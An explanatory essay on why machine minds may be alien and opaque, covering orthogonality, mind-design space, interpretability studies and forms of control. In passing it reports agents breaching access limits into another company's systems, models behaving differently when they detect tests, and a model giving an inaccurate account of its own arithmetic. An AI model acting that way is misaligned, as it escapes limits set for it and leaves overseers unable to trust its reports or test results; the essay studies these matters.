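# Non-human and opaque machine intelligence, and what it means for prediction and control

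## The argument and the ideas it rests on

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence pursue the aims people intend for it. One of its older arguments is about general machine intelligence, meaning a machine that can learn and do most kinds of intellectual task, whatever its inner design. Such a machine might not think the way people do, and its inner workings may be hard to understand. If so, the usual ways of predicting and controlling an intelligent agent may fail.

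The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the first part of the argument in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in 2003, when no such machine existed. He wrote that an artificial intellect might have neither humanlike motives nor a humanlike psyche, so nobody should assume that it would behave like a human or an animal. By September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was applying nearly the whole argument to his own company's models. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he wrote that machine intelligence comes from a "fundamentally different process" than human intelligence, so nobody can assume that it follows human principles by default. He added that no description that people can fully understand captures its overall action, and that its behaviour in unfamiliar situations is hard to predict.

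### The four steps

1. A general machine intelligence need not think as people do.
2. Its workings may be too hard for people to follow.
3. People predict an agent either by imagining themselves in its place or by knowing its design. Imagination misleads them when the agent's mind is unlike theirs, and they lack real knowledge of the design when they cannot follow the workings.
4. To control an agent, people must predict what an intervention on it will do.

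The words "need not" and "may" make the first two steps claims about what is possible, so it follows only that control could fail. Concluding that control will probably fail requires evidence that the machines people actually build are both alien and hard to read.

Being alien and being hard to read are independent properties. A human brain is hard to read and as human-like as a mind can be. Nobody can work out a friend's decision from the friend's neurons, yet people predict their friends fairly well, by imagining themselves in the friend's place. A chess program that engineers write by hand is the reverse case. IBM's Deep Blue did not choose moves as a person does, but its builders could have stated the meaning of every number in it, as *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?* points out. (That page is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book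 by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want the race to build superhuman AI stopped.)

Either method of prediction can make up for the loss of the other, so the argument works only if both fail. An opponent therefore needs to defend only one of them. The opponent might show that machines trained on human writing are human-like enough for people to predict them by imagination. In doing so, the opponent would have to avoid anthropomorphism, which means assuming without further argument that a non-human system thinks or wants as people do. Or the opponent might show that researchers can overcome opacity, which means that an observer cannot follow a system's inner workings well enough to explain what it does.

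Step 3 also leaves out another way people predict agents, which is from their track records. A bank, for example, lends to a stranger based on a credit history. AI developers rely heavily on this method. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a report for the news outlet Axios, describes laboratories testing a model as one would test a person, by setting it a task and watching. A few observations of a person can support many predictions, because the observer fills in the rest from a lifetime's knowledge of people. If the machine's mind is not human-like, the observer can't justify filling in the rest this way, and the record supports predictions about situations similar to the tests and little else.

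### How a present system is made

Today's leading systems are neural networks, programs that pass numbers through many layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its incoming numbers $x_i$ by weights $w_i$, adds them up with a constant $b$, and puts the sum through a fixed function $f$, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

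The result $a$, called an activation, goes to neurons in the next layer. The weights, including the constants, stay the same from one use to the next, while the activations change with every input. In a network that classifies images, early layers may learn to detect edges and later ones faces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, stresses that programmers don't write such detectors, which emerge in training.

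Training is repeated small adjustment. A language model is a network that takes in text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the" and the model gives "mat", the word that really follows, a probability of 0.20. A formula turns this into a penalty, or loss, $L = -\ln 0.20 \approx 1.61$. The training program then calculates, for each weight, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

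$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment. After the adjustment, "mat" might get a probability of 0.21, and the loss falls to about 1.56. This procedure is called gradient descent. Developers run it over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Nobody decides what a particular weight is for, which is why Pachocki described AI as "grown more than designed".

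This first stage, pre-training, produces a model that continues text. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further using chosen examples and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to outputs that people prefer or that pass a check, such as a correct answer in mathematics. Many models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

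An agent is a model inside a loop of ordinary software. The model produces text that contains a command, the software carries out the command on a computer or a website, and the result goes back to the model as new input, until the task is done. The loop matters to the argument because it removes a safeguard. A person still has to act on a chatbot's bad advice, but if an agent issues a command to delete a file, the software deletes it without waiting for a person to act.

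### Why having the weights is not an explanation

In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (2026), the amateur researcher James Henry separates two complaints people make when they call a model a "black box". The first is that nobody can look inside. This is true for customers, who only send and receive text, but false for anyone who has the weights, such as the developer, who can read every weight and compute every activation. The second complaint is that nobody fully understands what is inside, and this is true even for people who have the weights. Henry compares the model to the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had the full wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does.

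Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on any input and see the output. But this works one input at a time, and an agent's inputs include the world's responses to its actions, which nobody can list in advance. Running the model also doesn't show why it produced an output. *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?* compares this to a car's differential, the gearing that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. A description of the differential in terms of quantum fields would be true, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to know how the gears work. The arithmetic of weights and activations is likewise a true description of a language model, but at too low a level. An explanation would identify what patterns of activations represent and how they combine into an answer, and it would let a researcher predict the effect of changing a weight or asking a new question.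 Developers mostly lack such an explanation for language models, though they have one for programs they write by hand.

The code that AI engineers write and understand is easily confused with the AI itself. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains that this code adjusts the numbers, and that the numbers are the AI. An engineer may therefore know a great deal about how an AI is grown but understand very little of the result. Dario Amodei draws the same contrast with ordinary software in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to, but when a model summarizes a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it used one word rather than another. Amodei heads Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, and funds research on the problem.

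### What developers themselves say

VandeHei and Allen wrote in September 2026 that the people who build AI concede they "can't fully control" it because they don't fully understand how it works. This is the reporters' own summary, and the people they quote made narrower statements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences" of very capable AI, which is more about its effects on the world than about how a network works inside. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said that developers have much less power to design a model's specific behaviours than they have with traditional software, and that "you're sort of growing it." Evan Hubinger, who leads stress-testing of alignment at Anthropic, wrote that auditing models for misalignment "is starting to get really hard" and will need new techniques. Mallen's and Hubinger's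 statements bear directly on opacity, but neither of them said that control has already failed.

Some of them worry more about the trend than about the present state. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), Pachocki told reporters that monitoring AI models' thoughts would keep getting harder.

Company leaders have an interest in making their products sound awe-inspiring, but people with nothing to sell agree. "We don't know what makes a language model tick," the Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra told Quanta Magazine (2025). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made a rare public claim to the contrary when it told the British Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Neel Nanda, who runs a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of models, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false, and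 a partner at Andreessen Horowitz later conceded that it was.

People still disagree about what this lack of understanding implies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) found that no AI company disputes the lack of understanding, but that the companies deny people must fully understand a technology to tame or trust it. Amodei's own essay gives this some support, since it lists economies among the things that people understand, and sometimes control, in principle but not in detail. Whether the companies are right depends on what "predict" and "control" mean.

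### Prediction

A person may predict an agent's individual actions, the results it will reach, or the range of things it could do, and can sometimes predict one of these without being able to predict the others. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) note in *The ethics of artificial intelligence* that Deep Blue's programmers had to give up predicting its particular moves. Yampolskiy (2019) adds in *Unpredictability of AI* that they could still predict that it would try to win.

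For many purposes, people can predict an AI system well enough without knowing how it works. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate key indicators, such as a system's performance or safety, and treats forecasting its full behaviour as often unnecessary. People use AI partly to get outputs they could not have produced themselves. The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that all average 62.5 percent performance across a set of roads and weather conditions. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is, while another's follow no simple pattern. A passenger using the first system can look at a map and know whether to get in, without needing an explanation of the software.

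The range of a system's possible behaviour is harder to establish. This requires claims of the form "in no situation of this kind will the system do that". One failed test can refute such a claim, but passed tests cannot prove it when there are too many situations to try. Safety often depends on such claims because a single disastrous act can outweigh good average behaviour. Amodei argues that opacity makes harmful behaviour difficult to rule out, because developers who don't understand a system's mechanisms cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour they did not intend.

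### Control

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes control of an AI as the ability to stop it, reject its decisions and correct its behaviour at any time. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, prefer a wider notion, the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Theirs is control over one's own affairs, and people can lose it while every machine obeys its user. Courts that drown in AI-generated fake evidence are one of their examples. The four-step argument is about control over the machine, which takes several forms:

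- Setting aims means giving the machine goals that it will in fact pursue, including in situations unlike its training. People must foresee how the training will carry over, and Pachocki says that no satisfactory theory of this exists.
- Limiting means restricting what the machine can reach, such as files, networks or money. People need not know what it will try, only that nothing in its range gets past the barrier. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents did get past one, and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.
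- Correcting means changing the machine after a fault appears. People must foresee that the change will remove the fault and not merely hide it.
- Stopping asks for the least foresight. The switch has to work, and the machine must not be able to prevent its use.

Step 4 is therefore true, but in a weaker form than it first seems. Every kind of control needs some prediction, but seldom a forecast of individual actions. Engineers have long used feedback to reduce the need for prediction further. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather, because it measures the temperature and switches the heating on or off. The installer still has to know that the heater warms the room and that the thermometer is accurate.

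People can use feedback to control a machine that nobody fully understands under similar conditions. They must know which way their corrections push, and they must still be able to correct the machine after its first large error. They also need accurate readings, which are harder to get from a mind than from a room. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, developers who have tested it still do not know how it will behave in real use.

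## Why a machine mind need not resemble a human one

People who defend the first step of the argument usually describe a space of possible minds, in which each point is one way a mind could be built and human minds fill a small part. This description supports the claim that a machine mind could differ greatly from ours, but people often use it for the stronger claim that a machine mind probably will differ greatly.

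### The map of possible minds

The philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed in 1984 that researchers should chart this space. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) recounts that Sloman wanted a survey of what different minds can do, followed by a study of which designs would explain those abilities. He thought it was a mistake to divide the world into things with and without minds, or to place minds on a smooth scale, because he expected many discontinuities. In later work, Sloman added a second space, made up of the requirements a design might have to meet. He expected different designs to suit different requirements, with no single right design. For example, eagles use eyesight to hunt and bats use sonar, and neither sense is a worse version of the other.

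If Sloman is right, the human mind is a poor standard for judging other minds. Ball (2026), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, makes the same case for candidates including plants, bacteria and machines. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, points out that traits which occur together in people may occur separately in a machine. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, imagines an AI that is aware of its surroundings but has no emotions and cannot suffer.

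Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* maps the possible minds. All humans fit into a tiny dot. An ellipse around the dot contains minds that are smarter than people but still recognisably people, and a larger region around that contains minds that those might grow into. Everything else, including most possible AIs, lies outside these regions. Yudkowsky objected that people ask what "AIs" will do as if AIs were a natural kind, like humans. Two AI designs could have less in common than a person and a petunia, whose cells at least make their fuel with the same molecular machine.

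He backed this up by counting possible designs. If a design takes up to a trillion bits to specify, there are roughly $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ of them. Each is a chance for a claim about all minds to be false, or for a claim that at least one mind does something to be true. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Mind design space is wide* uses a billion yes-or-no design choices instead of a trillion bits. It concedes that most minds may still share some properties, and that the count only suggests that someone who dislikes such a property may be able to find an exception.

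*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) observes that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different only because we judge distances between minds by the range of humans we know. Under a microscope, their brains would show the same layers, types of neuron and chemicals, though Bostrom grants that differences which look small can have large effects. An intelligent alien's mind would be less like ours, but evolution would have shaped it too, so it might well care about food, injury or its offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. According to the Alignment Forum's *Mind Design Space* (2009), humans share their emotions and senses because the same pressures acted on their ancestors, and a machine has no such ancestors.

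### What the orthogonality thesis adds

Bostrom argued that intelligence does not reliably bring good aims with it, which would make a machine that thinks strangely more worrying. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. His examples of such goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi forever.

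The thesis depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This skill is useful for any goal. Someone good at planning routes can plan one for an ambulance or a getaway car. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

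Bostrom argues that a very intelligent agent would not necessarily discover what is morally right and act on it. David Hume held that beliefs alone never motivate anyone without some desire, and if he was right, discovering what is right would not be enough to make an agent act. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume's view, however. Even if moral beliefs can motivate, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or high intelligence might not produce those beliefs in the first place. A system might also be so alien that it had nothing much like beliefs and desires, and yet its builders could direct it at any goal.

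Bostrom also considers the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational, but Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at planning, which is all the thesis requires. An excellent planner that doesn't grasp moral truth is no less dangerous if a critic reserves the word "intelligence" for agents that do.

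The map mostly concerned how a mind is built, and the thesis extends the point to what a mind wants. The thesis is still only a claim about what is possible. Bostrom notes that it doesn't establish how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal, so it doesn't show on its own that real machines will want strange things.

### Two errors and a chess match

Yudkowsky and Soares warn against two habits of thought in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another supplement to their book. The more familiar one, anthropomorphism, might lead someone to predict that AIs will resent working without pay and take revenge. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superhuman AI to be catastrophic, but they reject this argument for it, because nobody has shown that an AI would have the machinery that produces resentment in people.

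An older example comes from the covers of pulp science fiction magazines, which showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off beautiful women. The illustrators seem to have thought of beauty as a property of the woman that any observer would notice. But beauty depends just as much on the observer, and a giant insect would have no particular reason to want her.

Mechanomorphism is the assumption that an AI must behave like a stereotypical machine, as in the story of an AI that destroys humanity by carrying out its task, never realising that people wanted something else. A system that is very good at predicting the world would realise this, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry that it wouldn't care. They trace both mechanomorphism and anthropomorphism to the assumption that a mind must work like a human one to work at all. That assumption leads people who see that a machine is competent to conclude that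 it must be human-like, and people who see that it isn't human-like to conclude that it can't be competent.

The world chess champion Garry Kasparov made the second mistake in 1989, when he told an interviewer that a machine would never beat him because intelligence included intuition and imagination. On 10 February 1996, he played the first game of a match against Deep Blue, which had White and gave up a pawn. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov called this "a wonderful and extremely human move." He might have played it himself. Black's pawns were scattered and the black king was exposed, so a strong player would sense, without seeing exactly how, that White could probably win the pawn back.

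Deep Blue didn't need that sense. It examined more than 100 million positions a second, following each line of play as far as time allowed. It then scored the positions at the end and chose the move that led to the best one. Kasparov thought the computer had sacrificed a pawn, but he later learned that it had calculated six moves ahead, far enough to see that it would win the pawn back.

Once Kasparov knew this, he used it. He changed the move order of a well-known opening, which would not have troubled a human opponent but left Deep Blue calculating without a good plan. He also avoided positions that gave it a concrete target, and he won the match. In the 1997 rematch, against an improved version, this approach worked for one game. In the second game Deep Blue passed up a large short-term advantage, which Kasparov, in *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, attributed to "a very human sense of danger."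 Later in that game it blundered, and he could have sacrificed a piece and perhaps escaped defeat. He resigned instead, because he trusted a machine not to miss such a chance. He lost the match 3½ to 2½. Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, quotes his more recent opinion that "brute computing force is ruling the world of AI."

Deep Blue found moves that Kasparov expected it to miss and made an error that he expected it to avoid. The case is good evidence that a process quite unlike human thought can produce results that people find inspired, and that human-like results are therefore weak evidence of a human-like process. Deep Blue also had no love of chess. A young player who lost all interest in the game would soon stop improving, but Deep Blue's method did not depend on interest.

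Chess is an unusually favourable case for this kind of machine, though, because its rules are exact and a program can look ahead without knowing about the wider world. Even in chess, Kasparov was partly right. Today's best programs combine search with a neural network that judges a position without looking ahead, and they play worse if either part is missing. So engineers who wanted only to win still added something that resembles a player's intuition.

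### The size of a space does not give probabilities

We can't infer that a machine mind will probably be unlike a human one just because human-like minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, though many people do. Yampolskiy's proof that the space is infinite helps to show why. He starts with a mind that has a favourite number $N$, copies it, and changes the favourite number to $N+1$. Repeating this gives infinitely many different minds. If the first mind is human, all its copies are human-like too, so the space contains infinitely many human-like minds and infinitely many others, and no definite fraction of them is human-like.

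Restricting the space to something finite doesn't solve the problem, because the fraction still depends on how one describes the space. *Counting arguments in AI safety* demonstrates this with Bertrand's paradox, an old puzzle about a circle of radius $r$ and an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on it. A chord is a straight line joining two points on the circle. If a chord is drawn at random, how likely is it to be longer than the triangle's sides?

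- Suppose you pick the chord's two endpoints at random. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first endpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the second endpoint falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
- Suppose instead that you pick a radius, then a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point is within $r/2$ of the centre. The probability is 1/2.
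- Or suppose you pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. It must fall inside a smaller circle of radius $r/2$, whose area is $\pi(r/2)^2$, a quarter of $\pi r^2$. The probability is 1/4.

A question about a "random chord" of a circle has no answer until someone says how the chord was chosen, because different random methods give different answers. A "random mind" has the same problem. It could mean a random computer program, a random setting of a neural network's weights or a random entry in a list of goals, and the proportion of human-like minds would differ in each case.

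Counting arguments also give wrong answers to some questions whose answers are known. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares them to the creationist argument that functioning proteins are too rare among possible proteins for nature to have found them at random. That argument fails because evolution doesn't draw proteins at random. Similarly, of all the weight settings that fit a neural network's training examples, far more fail on new examples than succeed. Trained networks still usually do well on new examples, because training doesn't draw settings at random either.

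One reader of *Counting arguments in AI safety* objected that, under any sampling method, AIs with goals friendly to humans will make up a vanishingly small share, unless a lot of very specific information is built into the method. The post's author replied with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, since most would produce blobs of brain. Yet the actual animals that are this intelligent very often have legs, because evolution favoured legs.

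The reader's condition matters more than the dispute suggests, because a huge body of human writing is the sort of specific information that could make an unlikely design likely. The same reader gave estimates, admittedly made up on the spot, of the chance that a superintelligent network would be friendly: practically zero for a random network, about 20 percent for one that started from a model pre-trained as models are today, and perhaps 50 percent after post-training. On these estimates, the chance of friendliness comes almost entirely from training. Friendliness is different from human-likeness, but the same reasoning applies to both.

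Yudkowsky drew a more modest conclusion from the map than people often do. He warned against generalising about all minds and recommended asking what a particular mind's makeup causes it to do. The objection doesn't undermine this advice. Counting possible minds is also still somewhat useful as a warning for someone who knows nothing about how a machine was made, but people know a good deal about how today's machines are made.

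### What today's training favours

The best reason to expect a machine mind to resemble a human one is that language models learn from what people have written. A model can better predict the next line of an angry letter if it represents how angry people think. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) builds on this idea, proposing that a model learns to simulate many kinds of character in pre-training, and that post-training then draws out and refines one of them, called the Assistant. On this view, a chatbot user is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing. The paper therefore recommends reasoning about the Assistant in human terms. This isn't anthropomorphism as defined earlier, because the paper gives an argument for it.

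Developers' preferences add to this effect. *LLMs roleplay characters* describes how companies want an assistant that is cheerful, friendly and helpful and never embarrasses them, and mostly leave the model to work out what sort of person behaves like that. The result often sounds like customer service. Some human traits also appear without anyone asking for them. Anthropic's research summary *The persona selection model* reports that the company's model Claude once promised to deliver employees' snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie, though Anthropic had presumably not trained it to say it wore clothes.

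People and models also have to deal with the same world, which gives them reason to divide it into similar categories. A reader of *The persona selection model* guessed that the mechanism a language model uses to recognise a sandwich works much like the one in a person's brain. Where models and people differ, as they may over a word like "virtuous", people probably differ among themselves too. Measurements are needed to settle how alike the two are.

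There are also good reasons to expect machine minds to differ from human ones, including how they learn. Shanahan once ran a DeepMind program that learned Atari games by trial and error. For hours he watched its gunship in *Space Invaders* achieve nothing, and then it became extremely good. A child would have seen objects and rules within minutes, but the program, in his judgment, had no real understanding of the game. It had no human text to learn from, so it is a better example of trial-and-error learning than of language models.

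Human writing also leaves out much of what made its writers human. A model can learn what people write about hunger without ever needing food. Experiences change a person, but a model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so it remembers a conversation only if the software keeps a record or the developers train it further. Software can also be fast, and people can copy it. Yampolskiy argues that two copies of a mind would soon grow apart, as twins do, once they had separate experiences. Copies of a language model, however, can hold thousands of separate conversations and keep identical weights. Bostrom expected that advanced software agents might also swap memories and download skills, so that a population of them would be less like a society of persons than a "functional soup". Such an agent might have little reason to care whether one particular copy survived.

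These facts about software hold however human the model sounds, but it is less clear how much they affect its thinking. A model that has learned from human writing may react in a human way to a situation no human faces. For example, it may discuss being switched off the way a person discusses death, even when another copy is running on the next machine.

The balance also depends on what developers train models on. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, also by Yudkowsky and Soares, notes that early models learned only to predict text, while more recent ones also learn from computer-generated mathematics problems and from the judgements of other AI models. A checker that marks answers to mathematics problems gives credit for a correct answer whether or not a person would have reached it the same way. This kind of training is more like Deep Blue's search for winning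 moves than like imitation, and the more of it developers use, the less a model's initial training on human writing guarantees that it will resemble a human mind.

### Are simple goals easier to build?

Bostrom wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values and dispositions. This was reasonable if a programmer has to write the goal down, because the goal of counting grains fits on one line and nobody has managed to write down everything people care about.

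The developers of language models don't write goals down. They start with human writing, which contains far more examples of people with complex goals than of single-minded ones. For this reason, Quintin Pope, a critic of Yudkowsky's pessimism, argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that developers would do better to start with an AI that has general goals and then narrow them. He thinks they could build Yudkowsky's example of an AI whose only task is to duplicate a strawberry, but that this would be the better way to do it.

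Bostrom's remark has held up poorly with regard to dispositions. Developers found it easy to get models that joke, apologise and encourage, but they have not yet built a general intelligence whose only goal involves sand. The remark still fits narrow systems, such as a program that learns to maximise a game score. It may also still be right about values, because a system could have a human manner and pursue goals that are not human.

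Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that a language model may imitate people without thinking like them. They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict the behavior of each drunk in a bar. She could become very good at this without getting drunk herself. If a language model is like the actress, we can learn little about the model itself from its fluent imitation of people.

The comparison to an actress works only if the imitator has wishes of its own. The actress had wishes before she entered the bar, but a model begins training as random numbers. A system that can write both a saint and a swindler must contain something that is neither, but that something might be only a skill. *The persona selection model* describes a spectrum of opinion on this. At one end is the "masked shoggoth", named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. In this view, an outer agent works the Assistant like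 a puppet, for its own ends. At the other end there is no such agent, and understanding the character means understanding what the system will try to do. Learning to predict text rewards accuracy and gives no obvious reason for an outer agent with its own aims to form. If such an agent does form, the most plausible other source of its aims is training on tasks with checkable answers, because that training rewards success by whatever means.

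A model's humanlike character may account for all of its behaviour, or it may be a mask over a different kind of mind. These two views predict nearly the same behaviour in ordinary conversation. Their predictions differ where human writing offers little precedent, such as when a model has to decide whether to help train its replacement. On the first view, the model should extend human attitudes to the new case, and developers can influence which ones. Marks and colleagues suggest doing this by adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data. On the second view, the stories would improve the character but not necessarily change the mind behind it.

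## How far present systems think as people do

A model can resemble a person in its answers, in how it represents things, or in the steps it computes, and it can have one of these likenesses without the others. A calculator and an accountant both answer 95 to 36 + 59, but they share none of the steps. Anyone who predicts a model's answer to a new kind of question by imagining what a person would say needs a reason to think that what produces the model's answers is human-like too.

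### How two networks add

Researchers understand the steps best in very small networks. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains almost completely how one such network adds modulo 113, which means adding numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. Hours on a 12-hour clock work the same way with 12, so 5 hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

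The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in its input showed that 5 comes after 4. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right and failed on the rest, which suggests that it had memorised them. After about 10,000 rounds of training it began to get nearly all the other pairs right, so it must have learned a method.

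The method uses waves. The network turns a number $a$ into a point on a circle by computing the cosine and sine of the angle $2\pi ka/p$. Here $k$ is a whole number, called the frequency, that fixes how many times the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ wind round the circle. To add $b$, the network rotates the point further, using an identity from school trigonometry. With $w = 2\pi k/p$,

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

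It does this for several frequencies at once and gives each candidate answer $c$ a score:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

Take $p=7$, $a=3$ and $b=6$. The sum is 9, and the remainder is 2. For $c=2$, $a+b-c$ is 7, so every term is $\cos(2\pi k)$, which equals 1 whatever $k$ is. All the waves peak there together. For any other candidate they are out of step. With frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the scores are:

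| Candidate $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With one wave alone, the right answer would outscore its neighbours only narrowly, by 1 to 0.62. Adding the other waves widens the gap. The real network relied on five frequencies out of a possible 56. When Nanda and colleagues deleted those five, the network did no better than chance, but it did slightly better than before when they deleted the other frequencies instead.

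No child learns to add using trigonometry, but Nanda and colleagues could recognise this network's method because mathematicians already knew the trigonometry it uses. The network's steps are therefore unlike a person's, but someone who puts in the work can understand them.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same waves in an image-generating network that learned to do these sums with pictures. But the waves are not inevitable. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led networks to qualitatively different mechanisms. These networks were not trained on human writing, so they are weak evidence about language models.

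In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model the company released in 2024, works out 36 + 59 when it has to answer in one word. They found that it uses two parallel paths instead of adding in columns, although it had presumably read thousands of explanations of that method. One path estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other uses what amounts to a memorised table to find the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

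The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, but they found no such steps in the trace. The model probably learned the two skills separately, learning to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written and learning to add through whatever changes to its weights reduced the loss.

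The researchers also tested whether the model uses the memorised table. The part of the model that responds to "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" was also active in texts with no visible sum. In one of these, a journal citation, the model needed the volume number and the journal's founding date to predict the year of publication. When the researchers replaced this part with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

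This evidence has limits. The researchers used the method from *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, which replaces parts of the model with more readable parts that approximate them. The trace therefore describes an approximation, and experiments like the swap are needed to check it against the real model. The model also answered in one word. If a model writes out a column addition, each digit it writes becomes input for the next step, so it may actually use the written method to get the answer. The contrast with people is also less sharp than it looks, because adults too know the one-digit sums by heart and often estimate.

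### How models and people group objects

Psychologists infer people's concepts from judgements of similarity, because they can't identify concepts directly from neurons. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three things, such as a tablet, a fox and a vent, and picks the one that fits least. A program then gives every object a list of numbers, one for each of a few dozen properties, and adjusts the numbers until they predict people's choices. To compare two objects, it multiplies their numbers property by property and adds up the products.

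Suppose a fox has 2 for the first property and 0 for the second, while a tablet has 0 and 2, and a vent has 0 and 1.5. The similarity of the tablet and the vent is $0 \times 0 + 2 \times 1.5 = 3$. The fox has a similarity of 0 to both, so it is the odd one out. Nobody specifies the properties in advance. People name each one afterwards by looking at which objects have high numbers for it. The property names for human judgements in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) include "animal-related", "metallic or artificial" and "food-related".

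Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million such judgements from models, covering 1,854 objects. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) identifies the models as ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. The judgements yielded 66 properties that people could interpret and that grouped objects much as people do. The properties also matched patterns of activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. Du and colleagues concluded that the models' representations share fundamental similarities with human ones but are not identical to them.

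However, these representations come from the models' answers, and a model trained on text about how people sort things could give human-like answers without sorting things that way for its own purposes.

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) showed an image classifier 24,102 photographs. For each set of three, they treated the photograph whose activations least resembled the other two as the odd one out. From these choices they derived 70 properties for the network, compared with 68 for people. Raters judged that people's properties mostly concerned what a thing is, while the network's more often concerned how it looks, such as round, green or stringy. Four other vision networks showed the same tendency. A person might group a lime with a banana because both are fruit, while such a network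 might group it with a tennis ball. The two would still agree on most everyday triples, because things of the same kind tend to look alike.

Language models also differ from people in how they rate the sensory and motor features of words. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had models from OpenAI and Google rate about 4,442 words on the same scales people had used. Some scales measured how exciting a word is or how easy it is to picture, while others measured how much one experiences the thing a word names by smell or through actions of the torso.

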